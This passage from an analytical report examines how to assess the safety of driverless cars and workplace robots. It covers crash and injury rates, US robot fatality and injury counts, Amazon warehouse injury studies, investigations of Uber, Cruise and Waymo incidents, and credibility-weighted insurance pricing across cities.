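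A fleet with a low crash rate could still increase harm if it added enough traffic. Waymo answers that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel its benefit, but that is not quite the right calculation. At 18% of the human injury rate, Waymo would have to drive more than five and a half miles, including empty ones, for each human-driven mile it replaced before injuries increased. That seems implausible where a taxi replaces a private car, but the result could be quite different where it replaces a bus ride or a walk, because there may be few human-driven miles to replace.

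### Companies without a denominator

The crash-rate and claims figures above cover only one driverless fleet, Waymo's, and early figures for Cruise suggest that companies differ a lot. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* reports that Cruise's driverless cars had 58.6 crashes per million miles in their San Francisco pilot and 63.9 after the pilot became a full service. Waymo had 14.1 in the same city under the same reporting rules. Those rules included trivial contacts, so the figures overstate the danger of both fleets, but that doesn't explain why Cruise had more than four times as many crashes per mile as Waymo.

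Zoox, the robotaxi company owned by Amazon, accounts for 53 of the Institute's 736 crashes. The researchers judged 10 of them possibly reportable to police, about the same proportion as for Waymo. None of the 10 is coded as driverless in the federal files, so at most they describe cars being tested with a person on board. Without Zoox's mileage for the period, the count doesn't show whether its crash rate was above or below the human rate. Ten crashes would be two and a half times the human rate if Zoox had driven 1 million miles, but a quarter of it if Zoox had driven 10 million.

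The study doesn't cover Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, which began in June 2025, after the Institute's data end. Like the other companies, Tesla doesn't publish the driverless mileage needed for the comparison. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to make every operator report its miles by month and place, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. They also want companies barred from redacting entire crash narratives, as some have done. When a company withholds its mileage and redacts its narratives, outsiders currently can't calculate its crash rate or judge how serious each crash was from a description.

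## Injury records of robots at work

Researchers can count the people robots kill or injure at work but can seldom calculate a rate, because almost nobody records how many hours robots run with people nearby. Even the counts are scarce. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) found accident statistics "surprisingly difficult to find", although there were more than 2.4 million industrial robots worldwide.

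Surgical robots are an exception, because hospitals count operations. Winfield and colleagues cite a survey of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013 that counted 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries in more than 1.75 million procedures. That is about 8 deaths and 80 injuries per 100,000 procedures. But a surgeon steers these robots, and some of the patients might have died anyway, so the figures are weak evidence about autonomous machines.

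### Deaths in US workplaces

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) is the main American count. Layne, who works at NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, found 41 deaths in the national census of fatal work injuries. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its written accounts for terms such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot played a part.

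| Detail in the written account | Deaths (of 41) |
|---|---|
| Stationary robot | 34 |
| Mobile robot | 7 |
| Robot hit the person while moving under its own power | 32 |
| Someone was maintaining the robot | 24 |
| Account mentions a robot cell, cage or curtain | 10 |

The accounts name the type of robot in 30 cases. Six deaths involved robots for die casting or injection moulding, four involved forklifts, four involved welding robots and three involved presses. Seventeen of the 24 maintenance accounts describe the task, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

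Fences do little to protect people whose job takes them inside. CDC (1985), discussing an early American death, noted that the barrier around the robot probably worked better against accidental entry than deliberate entry. Ten accounts mention a cell, cage or curtain, but more of the robots may have had one, since the writers may have left it out. Layne treats the figures for all these details as minimums. The share of accounts that mention maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but the accounts also became longer, so maintenance may not have become more dangerous.

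The total depends on the definition of a robot-related death. According to EHS Today, NIOSH had earlier identified at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, more than the 41 Layne counted over a longer period. Layne excluded cases in which the word "robot" only described the person's usual job, which may explain part of the gap. Layne also thinks 41 is too low, because the search left out words such as "manipulator".

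There were 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the last 13, while annual robot installations worldwide rose about eightfold. This is weak evidence that each robot became much safer. With so few deaths, the ratio of 22 to 19 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.1 from chance alone, so the underlying number of deaths per year could have fallen by a third or doubled. Worldwide installations are also a poor substitute for the hours American workers spent near robots.

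### Severe injuries and compensation claims

Since 2015, employers regulated by OSHA, the US federal workplace safety agency, have had to report every work-related hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet.

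*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* notes that pinching and pinning were among the most common causes of injury by stationary robots. This fits the crash tests in which even a light robot arm could break a trapped jaw. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards, sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, and more structured and detailed reports from employers.

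The OSHA reports also include an engineer in Cincinnati who lost a fingertip in April 2025 while clearing a jam in a robot cell that nobody had locked in the "off" position. RecallCheck's copy of the record lists the source of the injury as "machinery unspecified", so an analyst who searched only that field for robots would miss the case.

Electrical Contractor's *OSHA releases seven year lookback on workplace accidents* gives a total of 70,206 severe injury reports for 2015 to 2021, so the 77 robot accidents are about one in a thousand. The share could be low because robots are safe or because few people work near them. The reports leave out states that run their own safety agencies, such as California.

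Compensation claims include much milder injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, mostly for open wounds, bruises and sprains. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days of work. Six workers with permanent total disabilities accounted for 49% of the $8.3 million total cost, so the average cost of a claim depends heavily on their cases.

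Contact with objects or equipment caused only 58% of the Ohio claims. Overexertion, such as lifting robot parts or repeatedly loading a robot, caused another 21%. Falls, slips and trips caused 11% of the claims but accounted for 30% of the cost. The robot had no power in 202 claims. Limits on how hard a moving robot may press against someone would not have prevented these injuries.

Suresh and colleagues class 76% of the claims as "collaborative", but their category covers shared work such as welding and handling materials, and much of the data predates the 2016 force limits. The figure therefore doesn't show that modern collaborative robots are especially dangerous.

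### Why the counts do not become rates

The number of robot claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards helped, which is plausible. But the count would also fall if the factory workforce shrank or large employers began to insure themselves. The researchers could not calculate claim rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for every employer.

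Employee numbers would only partly solve the problem. OSHA already publishes severe injuries per 100,000 workers for each industry, but most of those workers may never go near a robot. The best denominator would be the hours that people spend within a robot's reach, split by task. Maintenance accounted for 24 of Layne's 41 deaths. If it takes up 5% of those hours, an hour of maintenance would be about 27 times as deadly as an average hour of other work near a robot. If it takes up half, an hour of maintenance would be only 1.4 times as deadly. An employer should respond very differently in these two cases.

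Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, nearly five times the number in the OSHA reports. But the OSHA reports include only severe injuries, and neither count comes with hours of exposure.

Underreporting also makes the injury count unreliable. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026) cites estimates that up to 70% of work injuries never reach official databases. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has added a code for "autonomous or robotic system failure", starting with data for 2023. The code should make some cases easier to find, but it may not cover those in which a robot crushes someone while working as designed.

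### Industrial robots and local injury rates

Another approach is to compare injuries from all causes in places with more and fewer robots. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) combined injury records from individual American workplaces with a measure of robot exposure in each commuting zone, an area within which people live and work. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers a year. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024) gives that increase as 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction in injuries at 16% overall and 28% in manufacturing, with no effect in sectors with less exposure to robots.

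The result is more credible because there was no effect where there were few robots. But the effect is surprisingly large. If it applied to all workers in a zone, each robot would prevent about nine injuries a year. If all the robots were in factories that employ a tenth of the workforce, and the reduction applied only there, the figure would be closer to one. That is still a lot for a machine that takes over the work of a few people, most of whom would not have been hurt that year. Either robots also make many colleagues' work safer, or zones with more robots differ in other ways that reduce injuries.

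The injury rate can also fall because dangerous jobs disappear, without the remaining jobs becoming safer. People who lose those jobs drop out of the workplace data, and any later harm to them appears in other records. Gihleb and colleagues found more deaths related to drugs or alcohol, and more mental health problems, in areas of the United States with more robots. In Germany, where they followed the same workers over time, a similar increase in exposure to robots reduced physical job intensity by 4% and disability by 5%, with no clear effect on mental health.

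Research elsewhere mostly finds that robots reduce injuries, though perhaps not immediately. VoxDev describes a 2025 study that links robots to safer workplaces in Chinese cities. Suresh and colleagues cite evidence from developing countries that injuries rose in the first years after robots arrived and fell later.

### Amazon warehouses with and without robots

Total injury counts can hide opposite changes in mild and severe injuries. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) found that robots in Amazon's warehouses were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, are those that cause people to miss work. Non-severe injuries include sprains and repetitive strain, which often lead to lighter duties but not time off.

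The data cover more than 140 warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science. The 2023 working paper by Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood lists its method as "difference-in-differences-in-differences". The basic method compares how injuries change over time in two groups of warehouses. This removes the effects of permanent differences between the groups and of changes that affect both equally. The third difference tests whether the gap between the groups depends on another factor, such as how busy the warehouses are.

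Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in minor injuries to a faster pace of work. Robots take over the long walks and heavy lifting, so workers stand in one place and repeat the same movements. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that the researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People in robotic warehouses called the work "not physically exhausting", but some had to pick items two to three times as fast as in traditional warehouses.

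Minor injuries rose especially sharply around Prime Day and the winter holidays. This supports the workload explanation, because workload increases in busy weeks while the robots stay the same. The inexperienced temporary staff brought in for busy periods would explain the gap only if robotic warehouses hired more of them or trained them less well.

Whether robots reduced harm overall depends on the starting mix of injuries and on how much worse a severe injury is than a less severe one. In this example, the injury numbers for the traditional warehouse and the severity weight of 5 are invented.

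| Per 100 workers a year | Traditional warehouse | Robotic warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Severe injuries | 6 | 3.6 |
| Non-severe injuries | 4 | 7.1 |
| All injuries | 10 | 10.7 |
| Harm, with a severe injury weighted 5 | 34 | 25.1 |

The number of injuries rises by 7%, but the weighted harm falls by 26%. With these numbers, robots reduce harm if a severe injury is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a minor one, and most people would accept that it is. A warehouse that started with many more minor injuries could get the opposite result.

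The definition of "severe" may also exaggerate both effects. If robotic warehouses have more light jobs to offer, someone with a sprained wrist might stay at work there but go home from a traditional warehouse. The same sprain would then count as severe only in the traditional warehouse. This probably doesn't account for the whole pattern, since it wouldn't explain why minor injuries rise so much in busy periods.

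Simpler comparisons of Amazon's warehouses contradict each other. The investigative news organisation Reveal found that serious injury rates from 2016 to 2019 were 50% higher in warehouses with robots, as Engadget reported. Reveal's *What are injury rates like at Amazon warehouses?* (2020) counts an injury as serious if it leads to time off or restricted work, which includes many of the injuries that Burtch counts as non-severe. Amazon says that injury rates in 2022 were lower at its robotic sites, by 15% for all recordable injuries and 18% for those that caused time off, according to Retail Brew's *Amazon says new robots will improve safety* (2023).

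Different definitions can't fully explain why these figures disagree. The effects that Burtch and colleagues found would produce Reveal's 50% increase only if injuries with time off made up about 23% of serious injuries in traditional warehouses. The same effects would produce Amazon's 15% reduction only if injuries with time off made up about 79% of all recordable injuries. Both can't be true of the same warehouses, so the years, the choice of sites or the way managers recorded injuries must also explain part of the disagreement.

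A count of all injuries includes harm that a contact test would miss. For example, a worker may strain a shoulder keeping up with a robot that brings shelves but never touches the worker. But the count alone isn't enough to tell whether such injuries come from the robot's speed, the production quota or the lack of variety in the job. Amazon could find out by lowering the quota in some robotic warehouses without changing the robots. If minor injuries fell to the level of traditional warehouses, the company could keep most of the reduction in severe injuries without the extra strains.

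### Mobile robots, delivery robots and humanoids

Mobile robots make up a different share of each American count.

| Count | Stationary | Mobile | Mobile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1992–2017 (Layne) | 34 | 7 | 17% |
| Severe accidents, 2015–2022 (Sanders and colleagues) | 54 | 23 | 30% |
| Ohio claims, 2001–2020 (Suresh and colleagues) | 937 | 64 | 6% |

The OSHA reports have the highest share and the most recent data, so the high share may reflect the growing number of mobile robots. The table doesn't include hours of use, so it doesn't show whether a mobile robot is more dangerous than a fixed one.

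None of these counts gives a separate figure for delivery robots or humanoids, so an assessor can't use them to get an injury rate for either. None includes 2025 or 2026. They also cover only people at work, so a child knocked down by a delivery robot on the pavement would not appear in any of them.

Companies that operate humanoids could begin to fill the gap by logging the hours their robots spend with a worker within reach. If they logged a million such hours without a serious injury, the rule of three would put the rate below 3 per million hours with 95% confidence. Amazon's warehouses had 7.7 serious injuries per 100 employees in 2019, according to a Reveal article in the AI Incident Database, or about 38 per million hours if each employee worked 2,000 hours. Five hundred humanoids would reach a million hours in a year if each spent 2,000 hours near a worker. A million hours would be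 enough to show whether the robots added much to the ordinary danger of warehouse work, but far too few to estimate how often they kill someone.

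## Investigations of single incidents

Investigators can reconstruct a single incident second by second to learn how an injury happened, which an injury count doesn't record. They sometimes find a hazard that was missing from the risk assessment's list of scenarios. Several incidents with driverless cars have enough published detail to check whether a careful risk estimate made the day before would have included them.

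### The pedestrian in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car fitted with the company's own driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car hit her at 39 mph, after dark, on a road lit by street lamps. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

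The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was early enough to stop, but the software kept changing its classification.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
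| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions, so it had no track showing that she was walking steadily across the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

When the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had also set Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming perfect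 sensors. The Volvo system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle such emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

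An assessor could easily have predicted the severity, since a pedestrian hit at about 40 mph is likely to die or be seriously injured. Estimating the likelihood would have been much harder, because the available records looked reassuring. Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. In the previous 18 months, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. The stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years.

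But 50,000 trips is only about 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, driving that far without a death rules out only death rates above about 490 times the human rate. The 37 incidents would also have drawn attention to the wrong problem, because they suggested that the main danger was other drivers rear-ending the car, and one way to reduce such crashes is to make the car brake less readily.

People at Uber knew that pedestrians might cross mid-block, because operators had occasionally met them and operator training covered it. After the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day along about 500 feet of the road, though a nearby concert probably raised the number. Uber had left this hazard to the operator instead of the software. Simulating one scenario of someone wheeling a bicycle across the road might have exposed the problem. When Uber reconstructed the crash with its September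 2018 software, the software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

Multiplying the software's failure rate by the operator's would probably also have underestimated the risk. Research cited by the NTSB finds that people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures when failures are rare. Improving the software can therefore make the operator less reliable, and an assessor who measured the operator's alertness in a car that failed every few minutes would overestimate how alert the operator would be in a car that failed less often.

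### The woman dragged by a Cruise car

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car (Hill, 2024, *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*). The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then set off again with her stuck underneath and dragged her 20 feet, according to Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report. She survived with serious injuries.

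Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the technical findings of Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. The car failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and misjudged its own position. As a result, it drove on instead of making an emergency stop.

An ordinary estimate would have included the first impact but probably not the dragging. Injury curves for pedestrians use the car's speed at first contact, and the collision-avoidance tests that Waymo used also end with the first conflict. Moving out of traffic after a collision is normally a precaution, so an analyst might even have listed it as reducing harm. To find this hazard, the analyst would have had to consider what the car would do after each collision if it didn't know where the injured person was.

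Crash counts would be unlikely to reveal the risk of a car dragging someone trapped beneath it either. Suppose a fleet hits a pedestrian once every 10 million miles, and in one of every 100 such collisions the person ends up undetected beneath the car. The fleet would then drag someone about once in a billion miles. Each such event would add one injury crash to the total, the same as if the car had stayed where it was.

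The case also showed that assessors depend on what a company discloses. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the DMV's stated reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that Cruise said it had tried to send regulators the full 45-second video, but that they received only part of it because of "internet connectivity issues". An assessor relying on an account that ended at the first stop would have recorded an ordinary collision started by another driver.

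Quinn Emanuel's investigation also had limits. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Smith also notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA, so the company did not hide it from every regulator indefinitely.

### Stopped school buses

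Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for such buses and then driving past them. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and the software could now treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and move the car.

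Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations. According to School Bus Fleet, five of them came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to say that updates were in place, and in one case a student was still in the road.

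*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes a later incident that seems to have had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. In a table of violations, this event would look just like the earlier ones, but changing the feature for priority vehicles would not have prevented it.

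In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had worked. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update therefore didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while roughly nine school months passed between the update and the review. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). In a hypothetical case with 20 incidents before the update and 30 after it, 60% would have come afterwards, but the monthly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. Waymo says in the same article that it has received no citations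 since March.

Any good list of hazards in city driving would include passing a stopped school bus. But an estimate of how often this happens, based on driving records up to August 2025, would have been out of date within weeks, while an estimate based on injuries would not have changed.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and moved quickly into the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). It had braked to 6 mph when it hit her, Carscoops reports. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance. The NTSB report is preliminary and does not yet give a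 probable cause.

This hazard would have been on the list, since a child running out from between parked cars is a standard test scenario. An injury curve would give a low chance of serious injury at 6 mph. It is harder to judge whether the car should have been going more slowly. NHTSA, which opened its own investigation, noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

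Braking slowed the Waymo car from 17 to 6 mph. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, the same braking would have stopped the car completely from just under 16 mph. If the child had appeared at the same distance ahead of a car doing 15 mph, it would probably have stopped short of her. Waymo said that its system reacted faster than a human would have, but comparing reaction times doesn't show the effect of a slightly lower speed, and neither does counting speeding violations.

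### Many cars failing at once

The school bus fault affected every car running the new release. External events can also stop many cars at once. Driverless cars stalled in the streets during San Francisco's power failure in December 2025. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars, some of which lost power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. No injuries were reported.

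According to a 2026 NHTSA recall notice, Waymo's cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. By 20 April, Waymo had tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps as an interim measure. In November, it paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The recall concerned faster roads, so the November incidents may not have involved the same fault.

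An assessor could have foreseen a power failure, a crowd or a storm, but a risk table normally treats each car separately. One stalled taxi gets a severity weight near zero because other traffic can get round it. If a hundred taxis stall together, they can close every route through a district, which is far worse than a hundred separate stoppages.

A backup can also fail if it is shared. Suppose that 500 cars each need a remote assistant once every five hours, and that each request takes one minute. Ten assistants can easily handle the 100 requests an hour. If something then confuses the whole fleet, each car might need help after every ten minutes of driving. The ten assistants can release only ten cars a minute, so about 100 cars will be moving at any time and the other 400 will be standing still. These numbers are invented, but a test with one car would not reveal this kind of problem,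 so the assessor would have to test how the whole fleet copes when many cars need help at once.

### Harms that crash counts omit

Waymo's comparison of injury crashes does not include stalled cars that hit nothing, even if they block an ambulance. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disruption to emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. After the July gridlock, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide rules on how autonomous vehicles should operate during major events and emergencies (*San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

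The risk formula can include such delays if someone measures them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that stalled cars delay ten ambulances by three minutes each, and that each minute of delay raises a patient's chance of dying by half a percentage point. The expected number of deaths is 0.15, about as many as human drivers cause in 14 million miles. Finding the real figures would require ambulance logs that record what blocked the road and for how long, and hospital data on what happened to the patients.

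Injuries from traffic violations are harder to estimate. Waymo argued in its recall report that its cars could still detect and avoid children while passing a school bus. That is a fair reason to put the probability of a collision per violation well below one, but it doesn't provide an estimate. The bus's stop arm exists so that a child's safety doesn't depend on whether the driver notices the child. A car that passes an extended stop arm removes one layer of protection, and the injury record may not show the effect for years.

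Regulators sometimes act before anyone is injured. According to another 2026 recall notice from NHTSA, Waymo's software might take a car into a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. In November, the California DMV ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a crash comparison, so waiting for a reliable injury rate would have left the hazard in place while its cars drove more miles.

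### Why cases don't give frequencies

These cases are a biased sample. Federal investigators opened their first school bus inquiry because of one media report about one car in Atlanta. Waymo's cars had by then driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA reasoned that similar earlier incidents were likely, which seems sensible, but a single video could not show how many there had been.

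The January incident in Austin illustrates the bias. Six vehicles passed the stopped school bus, one of them a Waymo. Four of the others passed while the Waymo was still waiting, and the fifth followed it. Only the Waymo became the subject of a federal investigation. That may be the right use of investigators' time, because a fault in Waymo's software or remote assistance could recur across thousands of cars, while a careless driver's mistake affects one. But anyone who judged from the published cases alone would conclude that only driverless cars pass stopped school buses.

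Comparing places has the same problem. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six, but Austin may have had more Waymo cars near its school buses, or more cameras to record violations. The difference in counts therefore doesn't show that the cars drove worse in Austin.

Investigations also leave out the crashes that a system avoids. If a driverless taxi stops for a child whom a distracted driver would have hit, nobody opens an investigation. The incident on the Austin street is therefore compatible with Waymo's injury record, which is far better than its human benchmark.

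A single case is enough to justify adding a scenario to the risk table, but estimating its frequency requires other data. The 12 citations in Waymo's recall report amount to roughly one per 1.4 million miles while the faulty release was in use, but most of those miles had no school bus in sight. If a car met a stopped bus once every 20,000 miles, the fleet would have had about 850 encounters and received citations in 1.4% of them. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm. If the district also used the footage to count the vehicles that stopped, it could calculate what share of Waymo cars and of human drivers go past.

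## Whether an estimate holds for new places, new software and rare disasters

An injury rate describes what one system did in one setting. Without knowing what causes the injuries, an assessor cannot be sure that the rate will hold if the system or the setting changes. This is the central objection to impact-based assessment, and as stated it is correct. For example, two driverless fleets with very different cars could each have 0.6 injury crashes per million miles in a city where 1% of their driving is in heavy rain.

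| | Rate on dry roads | Rate in heavy rain | Overall, 1% rain | Overall, 20% rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Car B | 0.5 | 10.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

If the company expands to a city where 20% of the driving is in heavy rain, car A's crash rate per mile stays the same and car B's quadruples. An assessor who has only the total can't tell which car the company has. Counting the rainy miles separately would show this after enough driving, but it doesn't help with conditions the fleet has never driven in. The cities in Waymo's comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so its 271 million driverless miles provide almost no evidence about snow.

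But a guarantee is a high standard, and mechanism-based methods seldom meet it either. The practical question is how much rates change in a new place or with new software.

### New places

Waymo's published data allow a rough test of whether an estimate from one city holds in others. Suppose an assessor had only the Phoenix results and wanted to forecast injury crashes in Waymo's other cities. The assessor could apply Phoenix's rate of 0.56 per million miles to each city, or multiply each city's human benchmark by 0.29, the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human benchmark in Phoenix.

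| City | Human benchmark | Forecast from Phoenix's ratio | Forecast from Phoenix's rate | Waymo's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.94 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 1.86 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

The plain rate gives the better forecast everywhere except Los Angeles. Human benchmarks vary more than threefold between these cities, probably in part because police recording and local driving habits differ, and these affect a driverless car's record less. But this is an easy test, because Waymo chose the cities and ran its own safety checks before offering driverless rides there. The Atlanta rate also comes from only about seven crashes. The results suggest that an injury rate from one warm American city can hold in another, but they are little help in forecasting the rate for winter driving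 in a city like Boston.

An insurer has to set a price before a new city has much of a record. Actuaries do this with credibility weighting, which blends local experience with experience from elsewhere:

**estimate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × rate elsewhere, where Z = n / (n + k)**

Here n is the number of miles driven locally, and k is the number of miles at which the local record gets half the weight. k should be large when each city's own rate fluctuates a lot and small when rates differ a lot between cities.

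*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied this to 648 federal reports of Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. The overall rate was 5.59 reported crashes per million miles, far above the injury rate because the reports include many minor crashes.

| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Local rate | Weight on local rate | Blended rate |
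|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply that k is about 56 million miles. If a new city had 50 crashes in its first 5 million miles, its local rate would be 10 crashes per million miles and its weight would be 5 / (5 + 56), or 0.08. The estimate would be 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × 5.59, which is about 5.9. If the city kept the same rate for 56 million miles, the estimate would rise to 7.8.

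The estimate seems to adjust slowly to local data. At the overall rate, 5 million miles would produce about 28 crashes, so 50 would be very unlikely by chance. Austin's own record still gets little weight because this calculation treats variation between quarters and software versions as noise, along with chance. Jang also gives a formula that allows only for chance. With the paper's estimate of how much cities differ, that formula would give Austin's record a weight of about 0.91 instead of 0.12.

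The larger k is probably too large. Jang's model implies that the main software version crashes about 14 times as often per mile as the previous one, which would be very surprising. More likely, the model divided the miles between the versions incorrectly because Jang had no separate mileage figures for each version.

For cities with no record, Jang measures how closely each resembles the cities that have one in road layout, population and human crash history. Jang finds Boston most similar to San Francisco, and Denver to Austin. The median forecasts are 0.68 crashes per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston, with very wide intervals (0.14 to 8.3 for Boston).

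All three medians are well below the rate of every city in the data. This may be because the published forecasting formula leaves out the effect of the software version. That effect multiplies the rate by about six for the main version, which would put Boston near 7, about the same as San Francisco. An insurer that based its Boston price on 1.18 might collect only a sixth of what it needed.

Jang tested the approach by hiding one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. A single rate from the other cities predicted about 345 crashes in Phoenix, but there were 134. Models that let the rate vary by city did far better, probably because they gave wide ranges instead of a single figure. But the similarity measure did no better than treating the cities as interchangeable. Jang calculates that even if similarity matters as the model assumes, it would take about twelve cities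 to show an advantage over a simpler measure.

An estimate from one city may not hold in another, even a similar one. Phoenix and Austin are the most similar pair, but Phoenix has the lowest crash rate in the table and Austin has the highest. The ranking also depends on which outcome an assessor tries to transfer, since Austin has the lowest injury crash rate of Waymo's five areas.

### New software

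After a software update, the fleet's past miles are those of a slightly different car. If the update changed only how the car parks, most of the record still applies, but if it changed how the software predicts what pedestrians will do, perhaps little does. An assessor can't tell which is the case from a crash count and has to look at what changed, so even a strictly outcome-based assessor needs some knowledge of how the software works.

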